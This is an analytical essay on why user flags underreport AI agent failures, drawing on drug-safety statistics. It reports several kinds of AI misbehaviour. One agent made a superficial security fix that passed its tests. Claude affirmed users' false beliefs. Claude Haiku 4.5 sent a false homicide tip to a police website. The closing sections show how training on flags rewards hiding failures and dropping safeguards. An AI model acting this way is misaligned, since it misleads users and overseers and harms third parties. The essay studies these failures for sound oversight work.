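In one case, an agent had to repair a program that built system commands from user input, which would let an attacker run their own commands. The agent added a check on the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The code passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs, and anyone skimming the changes would have seen edits in the right place. Inadequate protections had the highest risk scores, and they are probably also hard for users to spot because the code contains a real attempt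 at a fix.

In 22 of the omissions, the agent left out an entire protection that nothing in the existing code pointed to. Users can easily miss a dropped requirement like this outside programming too. Someone who asks for a refundable flight under £300 sees the price at once, but may not find out that the ticket isn't refundable until their plans change.

The figure of 170 out of 1,030 is not a reliable estimate of how often agents write insecure code, because the researchers chose tasks to find different kinds of failure and GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models. The study also had no users, so we can only infer, though fairly safely, that few people would have complained about code that passed its tests.

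Having a second model check the work may not help much. Four of the frameworks divide a task among roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer, all played by the same model. They produced 115 of the failures, and in the three most common patterns, which account for 87 cases, a reviewer let the problem through. (Since the study collected only failures that got through, it can't tell us what share the reviewers catch.)

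### Noticed too late, or blamed on something else

People can trace a harm to its cause even when it appears months later, if it is striking enough. Mothers had taken thalidomide months before giving birth, but a doctor might see 20 malformed babies in 100 such births instead of the usual one or two.

The harm from rofecoxib was much harder to notice. Merck began selling this arthritis painkiller as Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004, after a randomised trial found that it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events, from about 0.8 to 1.5 per 100 patients a year. A doctor with 100 patients on the drug would therefore have seen one or two of these events a year instead of about one. Hardly any doctor could notice that difference, and each heart attack had other plausible explanations. To see the extra cases clearly, researchers had to compare people who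 took the drug with similar people who didn't.

Even a striking harm doesn't guarantee a quick response. West German reports of malformed babies began in 1959, but thalidomide stayed on sale there until late 1961. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found a median of six years between the first published report of a reaction and the drug's first withdrawal in any country. The middle half of the drugs took between one and 15 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years.

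Those years are in addition to the time it takes for anyone to report the reaction. The median time from launch to first report was eight years for all the drugs and four for those launched after 1960. Earlier reports didn't shorten the time between report and action.

The review covers only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out harms that nobody connected to a drug. For 71% of the withdrawals, the best available evidence was case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. This may be partly because case reports can reveal only some kinds of harm. Liver damage, the most common reason for withdrawal, stands out in a patient who has no other reason to have it.

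The comparison with rofecoxib is only an analogy, and there seem to be no similar figures for how long agents' delayed harms take to surface. But it suggests that harms will go unreported when they make an already common problem more frequent. Suppose an agent that answers a shop's emails is slightly rude, and the shop loses two customers a month instead of one. The owner will probably blame prices or a competitor, because some customers always leave. If the agent sent every customer somebody else's bill, the owner would hear about it within the hour and know to check the agent.

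Tracing a problem can be difficult even for the person who designed the system. In the longest of Wu's incidents, backups to an external drive kept failing, and Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks. The Mac's operating system turned out to be denying scheduled jobs access to the drive and blocking some of the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal. In another incident, the agent saved a note in a file that happened to control the system's replies, and the user's messages went unanswered for 13 hours. Someone who didn't know the software might well have blamed the phone or the network.

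By the time a delayed harm appears, the operator may also have deleted the evidence. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited period and keeps conversations longer if users have rated them. *Who's in Charge?* therefore had to use only rated conversations to study changes over time. An operator with a similar policy who looks for the origin of an old harm will find only the tasks that users rated at the time.

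### Failures that users like

Some harmful results please the user. *Who's in Charge?* looked for these in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models rated each conversation, from none to severe, for its potential to distort three things:

- **Beliefs:** Claude confirms something false, such as a user's theory that the neighbours are spying on them.
- **Value judgements:** Claude decides for the user who is in the right, or whether a partner is a bad person.
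- **Actions:** Claude takes over personal decisions, for example by writing every message that a user sends to someone they are dating.

According to Anthropic, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Even at the low rate for beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. A model rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale.

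Besides potential harm, the researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in about 48 of every 100,000 conversations, and signs of distorted actions in about 18. They consider these figures minimums because they could see only one conversation at a time and many people never come back to say what happened.

To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers examined 563,612 conversations with user ratings from between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them overall. For all three kinds, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential. An operator who relied on ratings would therefore conclude that these conversations had gone better than average.

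Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had adopted a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't really their own. For example, some users sent a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because most of them still held those beliefs.

The drop after regretted actions is less reassuring than it sounds. The researchers often knew about the regret only because the user had expressed it in the same conversation, and a user who comes back to complain to Claude is also likely to click thumbs-down. A user who felt the same regret a week later and never reopened the conversation would not be counted as dissatisfied.

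The high ratings don't prove that people prefer distorting answers. Users rated whole conversations without seeing a different answer for comparison, and people who seek this kind of guidance may be more generous with their ratings. The researchers also tested a preference model, a model trained to score answers by how good people would find them. For each of 360 invented prompts, the preference model picked the best of 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. This selection made answers that took over the user's judgement neither much more nor much less common.

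Whether all of these conversations are failures depends partly on values. A person who asks for a ready-made message and gets one has received what they wanted, and according to the paper, the ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer. Conversations that reinforce false beliefs are more clearly failures. Claude most often reinforced such beliefs through flattering agreement, the trait that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

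### Harm to people who have no flag button

Many of the conversations in *Who's in Charge?* concerned people who weren't taking part. Potentially distorted beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling, and Claude told some users that their partners were "toxic" or "narcissistic". If Claude was wrong, its answer may have harmed the partner, but only the user could rate it.

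Agents that act on websites can also affect strangers. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site run by the Philadelphia police, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*. Anthropic also disclosed a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting.

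The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to the CBS News story *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model had sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and the Associated Press story *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) quotes them as saying that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". The people affected learned of the error from the operator, whereas flags are supposed to let them alert the operator.

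A user flag probably could not have revealed this, because the model had made up the task and no user was waiting for the result. The police received a useless tip from a stranger, and even if they had suspected an AI, they had no feedback button to press. This happened in a test, but a customer's agent could send the same form. The customer might then see a message that the agent had submitted it successfully, and have no reason to complain.

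### Can the agent report its own failures?

An agent receives the result of every step it takes, including many the user never looks at. If the agent mentioned anything suspicious, the operator could collect those remarks as a second kind of flag.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how well agents notice problems by deliberately breaking their tools. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and stock trading, for 1,920 runs in total. Most runs included a single fault. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error message: the tool timed out, was no longer available, or rejected the request because the name of an input had changed. The fourth kind returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. A language model then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had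 treated the result as a problem.

Agents treated 91.3% of the explicit errors as problems, but only 58.8% of the wrong values. The rates for the three kinds of explicit error were within one percentage point of each other, although each required a different response. This suggests that the agents were reacting mainly to the error message.

Even 58.8% is flattering, because the agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where nothing had gone wrong. Suppose they raise false alarms at that rate whether or not there is a fault. The share of wrong values that they really detect is then:

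(58.8% − 26.8%) / (100% − 26.8%) ≈ 44%

The same calculation gives 88% for explicit errors.

Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every step whether the result was as expected, but this did not help. The models noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, noticed faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than ordinary models from the same family. They changed their next action more often, but were no more likely to reach the same outcome as a run without a fault.

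All six models are smaller or older than the best ones now available, which may do better. Kraishan could also count a problem as noticed only if the agent wrote about it. That is the right test for an operator, since a suspicion the agent never writes down can't serve as a report.

False alarms are a serious obstacle. In the running example, 3,000 of 100,000 tasks are silent failures, and users flagged only 30 of them. If all 3,000 were wrong values of this kind and Kraishan's rates applied, the agents would mention a problem in about 1,760 of them. But the agents would also mention a problem in about 26,000 of the other 97,000 tasks, even if nothing had gone wrong in those. An operator who checked every task where an agent mentioned a problem would find a silent failure in only about one in 16, roughly twice the rate from picking tasks at random, which is useful but far from a solution.

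The experiment also covers only faults in the tools. If the agent itself has dropped a requirement, it may get no odd result to react to. A separate model can review the finished work instead. Wu had one review the assistant's output every day, and it found real problems, including an invented claim. But it had bugs of its own, one of which made it wrongly report that a text had been cut short. Such a reviewer also needs criteria for what counts as a failure. An agent that files a false tip because it treats doing so as its task would not report that as an error.

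### A checklist for predicting missing flags

An operator can list the ways a product might fail and ask the questions below about each one. A single "yes" can make flags rare, because if nearly all cases are lost at one step, few are left to be flagged. The answers are predictions, which the operator can test by checking a random sample of tasks. The examples are for an imaginary agent that pays a small company's bills.

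| Question | Example | Step at which the flag is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Would a wrong result look the same to the user as a right one? | The agent pays an invoice on which the supplier added up the total wrongly. | Notice |
| Is the failure something that didn't happen? | It never claims a discount for paying early. | Notice |
| Does checking the result take expertise, or longer than the task saved? | It records a purchase under the wrong tax category. | Notice |
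| Will the harm appear only after the user has moved on? | The tax office charges a penalty a year later. | Notice or trace |
| Does the same harm often happen for other reasons? | A supplier that the agent often pays late raises its prices. | Trace |
| Would the user be pleased with the result at the time? | It assures the owner that a doubtful expense is tax-deductible. | Judge worth flagging |
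| Would the user think the problem too small to report, even if it happens to thousands of people? | It rounds every payment up by a few pence. | Judge worth flagging |
| Does the harm fall on someone who can't open the feedback form, or doesn't know that an agent was involved? | It emails one supplier's bank details to another. | Record |
| If the operator also relies on the agent's own reports, could the failure happen without an error message? | The bank's system returns an out-of-date balance, and the agent accepts it. | The agent doesn't report it either |

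## Reading a rise or fall in flags

An operator who doesn't know how many failures go unflagged can still watch for changes in the number of flags. If users flagged 30 silent failures last month and 90 this month, the agent may have got worse, more people may have used it, or people who used to put up with the problem may have started to complain. Drug regulators face the same ambiguity in reports of side effects, and they use a statistic that removes part of it.

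### The reporting odds ratio

A regulator often doesn't know how many people took a drug, so it compares reports with other reports. The reporting odds ratio measures whether one kind of report is over-represented for one product compared with others. In the running example, users of the agent (model A) sent 235 flags, 30 of them about silent failures. Suppose the operator's other models drew 470 flags, 60 of them about silent failures.

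| | Flags about silent failures | Flags about all other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 205 | 235 |
| Comparison models | 60 | 410 | 470 |

The ratio divides the odds in the first row by the odds in the second:

reporting odds ratio = (30 / 205) / (60 / 410) = 1

A flag about model A is therefore no more likely to concern a silent failure than a flag about the other models.

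The ratio is useful because much of the under-reporting cancels out. Suppose the flagging chance is always a product factor times a failure-type factor. Model A's product factor might be low because its flag button is hard to find. The factor for silent failures is low whichever model produced them. Let *S*₁ and *O*₁ be the true numbers of silent and other failures for model A, and *S*₂ and *O*₂ the numbers for the comparison models. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the product factors, *f* the factor for silent failures and *g* the factor for the others. The expected ratio is then:

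(*S*₁*p*₁*f* / *O*₁*p*₁*g*) / (*S*₂*p*₂*f* / *O*₂*p*₂*g*) = (*S*₁ / *O*₁) / (*S*₂ / *O*₂)

Each product factor cancels within its own row, and *f*/*g* cancels because it appears in both rows. This leaves the odds ratio among all failures, flagged or not, which the operator can calculate without knowing any of the four factors.

Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, proved this for drugs. Under-reporting biases the ratio when it is specific to one reaction to one drug, but not when it equally affects all reports, all reports about one drug, or all reports of one reaction. The size of the specific kind can't be measured from the reports alone. In the paper's example, patients on chemotherapy expect hair loss and rarely report it, but people who take terbinafine for a nail fungus, a mostly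 cosmetic problem, report it relatively often. Similarly, people who use an agent for bookkeeping may flag a wrong total more readily than people who use a different agent to write stories.

The ratio describes the mix of failures, not their number. If an update made every type of failure twice as common in model A, both entries in its row would double and the ratio would still be 1. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that such ratios can't show how often a harm occurs or rank products by risk.

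A fix can also make the ratio go up. Suppose the operator eliminates half of model A's obvious failures, and flags about them fall from 200 to 100. Flags about silent failures stay at 30, but flags about all other failures fall from 205 to 105, so the ratio for silent failures rises to 1.95. If the comparison models have the same mix of failures as model A had before the fix, the true odds ratio rises only to 1.4. The cancellation is inexact here because "all other failures" combines types with very different flagging chances, and the fix changed their proportions. Comparing silent failures with obvious ones alone would give the correct answer, 2.

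### What one news story does

Suppose a newspaper reports that model A leaves rows out of spreadsheets. Users start to check their totals, and the chance that they flag a silent failure triples from 1% to 3%. Nothing else changes, so flags about silent failures rise to 90 and the others stay at 205:

(90 / 205) / (60 / 410) = 3

The agent works as it did before. A significance test wouldn't reveal the mistake. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1 to 4.3, well above 1, but it accounts only for random variation, not for a change in what people choose to report.

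Publicity distorts the ratio when it is about one failure of one product. Drug safety researchers call the extra reporting it causes notoriety bias. If the story had been about AI agents in general and had tripled flags about silent failures for every model, the comparison models would have received 180 such flags and the ratio would have stayed at 1.

*Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the World Health Organization's database. Up to 1998, the database contained one report linking autism to the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. In 1999 it received 42, compared with the 0.4 expected from the rest of the database. A fraudulent paper, since retracted, and the attention it attracted caused the increase. Reports of autism after other vaccines also became disproportionately common.

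Publicity can also reveal real harms that nobody was reporting. Before French regulators issued a safety alert about pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, the national database held no reports of heart-valve disease in people taking it. Afterwards it received 63, five of which described cases from before the alert. Pergolide does damage heart valves, so the earlier count of zero was misleading.

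An operator can use a burst of publicity to estimate roughly how often users were flagging a failure before. If flags triple while the failure stays equally common, the chance of a user flagging it was at most a third before the publicity, since the chance now can't exceed 100%. In the example it was only 1%, so the bound is weak, but it does show that users weren't already flagging most cases. The operator can also search its logs for the same error in tasks from before the story. If the error was just as common then, the rise in flags came from the publicity rather than a change in the agent.

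### How often publicity matters

Researchers examined four alerts in France, including the one about pergolide. Reports of the relevant harm rose after all four. After the other three, they rose from 25 to 63 for muscle breakdown with statins, from one to 16 for strokes with newer antipsychotics, and from two to seven for tuberculosis with infliximab, an arthritis drug. The reporting odds ratio for infliximab nevertheless fell, from about 1,500 to 430, though both ratios have very wide margins of error because there were so few reports.

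The effect is much less regular in American data. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* (Ravindra Reddy, K Viswam and colleagues, 2019) compared reports for 31 drugs in the year before and the year after a safety alert or label change. Reports increased for 11 drugs and fell or stayed the same for 20. The paper concluded that notoriety bias doesn't exist in the database, which goes too far, because a test that finds no typical change across 31 drugs can't rule out a large change for a few.

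Reports may also rise after an alert for unrelated reasons. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) allowed for this in *Stimulated Reporting* by giving each drug a sham alert, dated five quarters before the real one. They could compare the two for 43 drugs. In the following two quarters, reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, and by at least 50% after seven of each. Without the sham alerts, readers might have attributed the increases to the real alerts, although increases were just as common after the sham dates.

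Their results for specific side effects are harder to interpret. Over four quarters, reports of the side effect named in the alert rose after 30 of 61 real alerts and 49 of 61 sham ones, which might suggest that alerts discouraged reporting. But the year after each sham alert was also the year before the real one. Reports often climbed during that year, perhaps because of the problem that led the FDA to act, so the real alert was compared against a high baseline. The researchers also required at least five reports of the side effect in the quarter before the alert, a rule that would have excluded pergolide, which had none.

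Moore, Morrow and colleagues (2020), in *US Food and Drug Administration Safety Advisories and Reporting*, looked at 16 FDA advisories. Reports of the side effect in question became much more common after four, somewhat more common after three, and didn't change significantly after seven. They couldn't evaluate the other two. The most extreme case was bladder cancer with pioglitazone, a diabetes drug. Bladder cancer accounted for 63 of the drug's 700 reports in the two years before the advisory and 1,351 of 1,687 in the year after. The drug also drew more than 10,000 lawsuits, which ended in a $2.4 billion settlement. Moore and colleagues suspect that lawyers' advertisements for clients can raise reporting, although only two of the reports after the advisory carried a code for litigation. They also note that large numbers of lawsuits may reflect serious and widespread harm.

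Most alerts change reporting little, but a few change it greatly. An operator therefore has to examine each story, and what happened to flags around it, separately instead of dividing flags by a standard publicity factor.

### Complaints about phantom braking

The closest AI example is "phantom braking", in which Tesla's driver-assistance software slows the car suddenly for no visible reason. In February 2022 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into 416,000 vehicles after receiving 354 complaints. Owners had sent hundreds of complaints that month after a *Washington Post* story, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla 'phantom braking' issue is focus of federal safety probe* (2022). The total rose to 758 after NHTSA announced its investigation, according to InsideEVs.

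The story can't explain the whole increase, because it reported that complaints had already risen sharply. Tesla had also changed the software the previous autumn, when it withdrew a test version that gave false collision warnings and put drivers back on an earlier one. The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Looking Into Tesla Vehicles Over 'Phantom Braking'* (2022) said it was unclear whether Tesla had botched the fix or the press had encouraged more people to complain. Both could be true, and we could tell them apart with a record of how often cars braked with nothing in front of them, but not from the number of complaints.

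The regulator eventually closed the investigation, which by then covered nearly 695,000 vehicles. OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026) gives three reasons: reports had dropped sharply after software updates, nobody had reported a crash or injury, and the regulator considered the risk low. The updates may well have worked, but we would expect fewer complaints four years after the headlines anyway, since many annoyed owners had already complained and others may have got used to the braking or sold the car.

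### One kind of flag can hide another

The invented story about missing rows also lowered the share of flags about model A's other failures, from 87% (205 of 235) to 69% (205 of 295), although users flagged those failures just as often. A reporting odds ratio depends on such shares, so a surge of flags about one failure lowers the ratio for all the others, an effect called masking.

The effect is largest for the obvious failures. Suppose that 400 of the comparison models' flags concern obvious failures, 60 silent ones and 10 delayed harms, which is the same mix model A had before the story. Model A's ratio for obvious failures was 1. With 60 extra flags about silent failures it becomes:

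(200 / 95) / (400 / 70) ≈ 0.37

Flags about obvious failures could now rise to 2.7 times their old number before the ratio returned to 1, so an operator who waited for a ratio above 1 would miss a serious deterioration.

Masking can also work through the comparison group. The antidepressant venlafaxine went on sale in the United States in the 1990s, and some patients taking it developed rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. Statins are well known to cause the same condition and account for 43% of all reports of it in the WHO database. Fusaroli and colleagues explain that the statin reports inflated the number expected for any other drug. Up to 2003 there were 15 reports for venlafaxine, fewer than the 23 expected. With the statin reports removed, there were 14 reports against an expected 6. The excess would therefore have been visible in 2003, but in the full database it appeared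 only in 2010.

Reports unrelated to a scandal can also hide side effects. In *When More Is Less*, Klein, Scholl and colleagues studied what they call precautionary reports. In these, a company passes on something that happened to a patient, such as the death of someone terminally ill, with no sign that the drug caused it. Many come from support programmes through which companies keep in regular contact with patients. Such reports made up 59% to 89% of the total for the three drugs they examined in the Dutch database. Removing them revealed 16, 8 and 5 disproportionately common side effects for the three drugs respectively. It also eliminated 27, 101 and 26 apparent ones, including "hospice care".

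An agent's operator could create the same problem by asking every user for a rating after every task, if this produced thousands of flags with no stated reason. The operator can recalculate the ratios without the publicised or uninformative flags, as the drug researchers did, but it is simpler to divide the number of flags of each type by the number of tasks. Model A still has 205 flags about other failures per 100,000 tasks, however many it gets about missing rows. In the pioglitazone data, reports of anything other than bladder cancer fell from 91% of the total to 20%, but their number barely changed, from about 80 a quarter to 84.

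### The Weber effect

Reporting may also change with a product's age. The Weber effect is the claim that side-effect reports for a new drug peak about two years after approval and then fall. It comes from a 1984 paper by J.C.P. Weber on seven anti-inflammatory painkillers in Britain. If it held generally, fewer reports in a drug's third year would not be evidence that doctors had learned to use it more safely.

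Weber's own claim was more limited than the popular version. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, point out that he attributed the decline to fewer reports of mild or trivial reactions. Doctors kept reporting serious ones, such as perforated ulcers, at a fairly constant rate. Under British guidelines at the time, doctors were also supposed to pay special attention to side effects during a drug's first two years on the market. A peak in reports at the end of year two may therefore have reflected those guidelines as much as human nature.

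American reports on five anti-inflammatory drugs later showed a similar pattern, but reports on antidepressants did not show it consistently. *Adverse event reporting with selective serotonin-reuptake inhibitors* (2003) found a Weber effect for fluvoxamine but not for fluoxetine, paroxetine or sertraline. Reports on fluoxetine peaked in its third year and again in its tenth and twelfth, while reports on paroxetine and sertraline increased five to eight years after launch. The paper suggests that reports peak one or two years after regulators approve a drug for a new use.

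In the largest of these tests, Hoffman and colleagues followed 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010, using 334,984 reports. Typically, reports rose for about nine months and then stayed roughly level for the rest of the four years. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a steady decline after the second year, only six had one. Most of the researchers worked for a company with its own platform for analysing FDA reports, so they had an interest in finding the data reliable. They also had no figures on how many people took each drug. If use was growing, a level number of reports would mean that reports per patient were falling.

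Of 15 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2004 and 2007, 13 drew more reports in their second year than in their first, but none then followed Weber's pattern of continuous decline. Researchers could estimate the number of reports per thousand units sold for seven of the drugs, and that rate fell in the second year for five. A doctor who saw only the number of reports might have thought these drugs were becoming more dangerous, when reports rose mainly because sales did.

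A more recent European analysis, *Diverging Safety Signals*, looked at three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Reports peaked at the end of the second year for one drug and kept rising for another. Together, these studies give good evidence that reporting changes as a product ages, but almost none for a two-year peak consistent enough to assume in advance and correct for.

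### After an agent's release

No published study seems to have tracked flags about an unchanged agent from its launch, so it is unknown whether agents have anything like a Weber effect. A two-year cycle is hard to imagine when an operator replaces the agent every few weeks or, like Cursor, every few hours. Shorter cycles are plausible, but there are reasons to expect both rises and falls in flagging.

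Novelty could increase flags if people test a new agent on odd tasks and want to tell the company what they find. It could also reduce them, because early adopters of a product tend to like it more than later buyers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) gives this difference as one reason why verdicts might get harsher on Arena, a website where people judge AI models' answers, even if the models stay the same. The paper's other reason is that people raise their standards as they get used to better AI. To separate these explanations, it proposes tracking the same judges' verdicts on the same models. If each person stays equally strict but the average verdict gets harsher, the mix of judges has changed.

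People's opinions of an AI system can change with repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 1,996 people talked to AI models over a month and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. At first they found models that sought a relationship with them more appealing, but the appeal declined with exposure. They also found models more engaging and likeable at first in emotional conversations, but this advantage shrank by about 0.2 points per session, or about four points over 19 sessions, which is roughly the average number of ratings per person. This is evidence of habituation in ratings, but flags may change differently. A bored user may give a lower score without reporting a failure, and a user who has got used to an agent's mistakes may stop reporting them.

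Dissatisfied users may also leave, which can make an agent look better than it is. Suppose 200 of model A's 1,000 users give it hard jobs. Of their 20,000 tasks, 3,000 fail, and they flag 150 of the failures. The other 800 users give it 80,000 easier tasks, of which 3,500 fail, and they flag 85. If half of the first group stops using the agent, total flags fall from 235 to 160. Dividing by the number of tasks corrects only part of this drop. The rate still falls by 24%, from 235 to 178 flags per 100,000 tasks, even though the agent does no better than before on either kind of task. Something similar may happen in drug reporting when patients stop taking a drug that disagrees with them, but software users can leave much faster.

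Changes to the feedback form can have effects just as large. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes a rise in German reports about ADHD drugs between 2017 and 2018 to new rules on which non-serious reports companies had to forward. Most of the increase came from consumers and non-serious cases, as one would expect if the rules caused it. Reports fell between 2021 and 2022, perhaps because people gave priority to reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines. For an agent, the equivalents would be moving the flag button, asking for a written reason, or launching another product that leaves users with less patience for reporting the agent's errors.

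Adding a feature to an agent is like approving a drug for a new use. An agent that could only draft emails and can now send them will attract different tasks and users, and mistakes that were harmless in a draft will affect other people. Flags may therefore rise even if the agent makes the same number of mistakes. Operators should track flags separately for each feature, measuring time from that feature's launch.

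### What to check before calling a fall an improvement

If flags drop after an update, the quickest explanations to test are problems with the data, followed by changes in who uses the agent and what they choose to report. Checks that require running another version or reviewing tasks by hand come last.

1. **Chance.** A fall from 235 flags to 200 over the same number of tasks is about 1.7 times the standard error, and luck alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly one time in ten. This assumes that flags are independent. They aren't if one angry user sends 20 of them, or if many people report the same event. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, had about 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The operator should count separate users and separate incidents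 as well as flags.

2. **Recording.** Did the form, the position of the button or the rules for deleting duplicates change? Did a backlog arrive in the earlier period? Moore and colleagues couldn't evaluate the advisory on varenicline, a drug for people trying to stop smoking, partly because the FDA had received 26,000 old reports in a single quarter. The next quarter would have looked like a dramatic improvement.

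3. **Delay.** The newest version has had the least time to collect flags. If 60% of flags normally arrive within a week, 90 flags after one week suggest an eventual total of about 150. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* makes this kind of correction by estimating how long reports take to arrive. It won't help with harms that take longer to appear than the operator has been collecting flags.

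4. **Amount of use.** The operator should compare flags per task, not totals. Researchers without an operator's logs have to find substitutes for the number of tasks, such as the miles driven by autonomous cars in California. An operator should also check that a "task" still means the same thing. If the new version splits one job into five recorded tasks, the rate falls by 80% with no change in the work.

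5. **Users and tasks.** Comparing people who used both versions, on similar tasks, removes much of the effect of departures. Otherwise a change in who uses the agent can look like a change in the agent. Fusaroli and colleagues found 36 reports of stunted growth after polio vaccination where they expected 11, but the vaccine mostly goes to small children, the people in whom doctors notice stunted growth. Among children under two (excluding newborns) there were 34 reports against an expected 31. For agents, the split between programming and other work is especially important, because programmers notice more of the failures.

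6. **Publicity and severity.** A fall may simply be the end of a burst of attention. The operator can calculate the same before-and-after change around several earlier dates when it released nothing, as Hoffman and colleagues did with their sham alerts. If flags often fall that much, the update deserves little credit. It should also separate serious failures from trivial ones, since Weber's decline came only from the mild reactions. A fall limited to small annoyances may mean that users have stopped bothering to report them.

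7. **The old version, at the same time.** Assigning users at random to the old or new version exposes both groups to the same news, the same form and the same season. A difference in flags then comes from the versions themselves, apart from luck. But it may still be a difference in how easily users notice failures, because an agent can learn to draw fewer flags without failing less.

8. **A random audit.** Reviewers check randomly chosen tasks from both versions, without knowing which version did the work or whether anyone complained. If they find the same failure rate in both, to within sampling error, the fall in flags is not good evidence of improvement. Reviewers can miss silent failures too, so they need enough time and expertise to check results that looked fine to the user.

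## What training on flags rewards

An agent trained on flags can learn to draw fewer of them without failing less, and the arithmetic of the reward shows why. Suppose that training counts each flag as −1 and everything else as 0. (This is the reward described earlier minus 1, so it favours the same behaviour.) Let *n*ᵢ be the number of failures of type *i* and *q*ᵢ the flagging chance for that type. The expected total reward is then:

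expected reward = −(n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + n₃q₃ + n₄q₄)

In the running example that is −(200 + 30 + 5 + 0) = −235. Preventing one failure of type *i* raises the reward by *q*ᵢ, so the pressure to fix a failure is proportional to its flagging chance:

| Type of failure | Reward for preventing one | Reward for preventing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0.10 | 200 |
| Silent | 0.01 | 30 |
| Delayed harm | 0.005 | 5 |
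| Harm to third parties | 0 | 0 |

Preventing an obvious failure earns 20 times as much reward as preventing a delayed harm, even if the first is a typing error and the second is a security hole. Severity affects the reward only if it makes users more likely to flag the error. Training may still reduce the errors that users rarely flag, because an agent that gets better at programming in general will probably leave fewer security holes too, but the reward does not ensure this.

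### Fixing failures or hiding them

Each term in the formula is a product, so the reward rises if failures become rarer or if users become less likely to flag them. For example, one change to the agent might fix 800 obvious failures, while another might make 1,000 obvious failures silent.

| | Before | 800 fixed | 1,000 made silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious failures | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Silent failures | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
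| All failures | 6,500 | 5,700 | 6,500 |
| Flags | 235 | 155 | 145 |

Training favors the second change, even though it fixes no errors. An agent that sometimes books a flight on the wrong day could produce it by leaving the date out of its confirmation message. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) formally defines an action as "observation-interfering" if it leaves the human with a less informative signal than some other available action would have.

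Fixing one failure is worth slightly more than hiding one (0.10 against 0.09). In general, hiding a failure earns this fraction of the reward for fixing it:

1 − (flagging chance when hidden) / (flagging chance when obvious)

In this example, hiding a failure raises the reward 90% as much as preventing it, so training favors hiding if the agent can hide more than ten failures for every nine it could prevent. That seems likely for many tasks, since leaving a date out of a message is easier than booking the right flight. Hidden failures also tend to persist, because preventing a failure that is already hidden raises the reward by only 0.01, a tenth as much as before it was hidden.

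Training on flags can make an agent's messages more misleading even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A language model's outputs vary, and some of its messages will leave out the date. Users flag those less often, so training makes similar messages more likely, whether or not the model represents what the user believes. The misleading messages do have to occur sometimes for training to strengthen them. The comparison therefore shows which change the reward favours, but not how quickly training will produce it.

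### When avoiding a failure has a cost

Suppose 10,000 of the tasks involve posting something online, and the agent could prevent all 500 harms to third parties by checking each post for private details. The check takes two minutes, and one user in 1,000 flags the delay. The check therefore adds 10 flags and prevents none, so training rewards dropping it. Preventing all 1,000 delayed harms would remove only five flags, so training would also drop a safeguard that did this if six users flagged it. If a safeguard neither adds nor prevents flags, training on flags neither rewards nor penalises it, and the agent may keep or lose it as a side effect of other changes.

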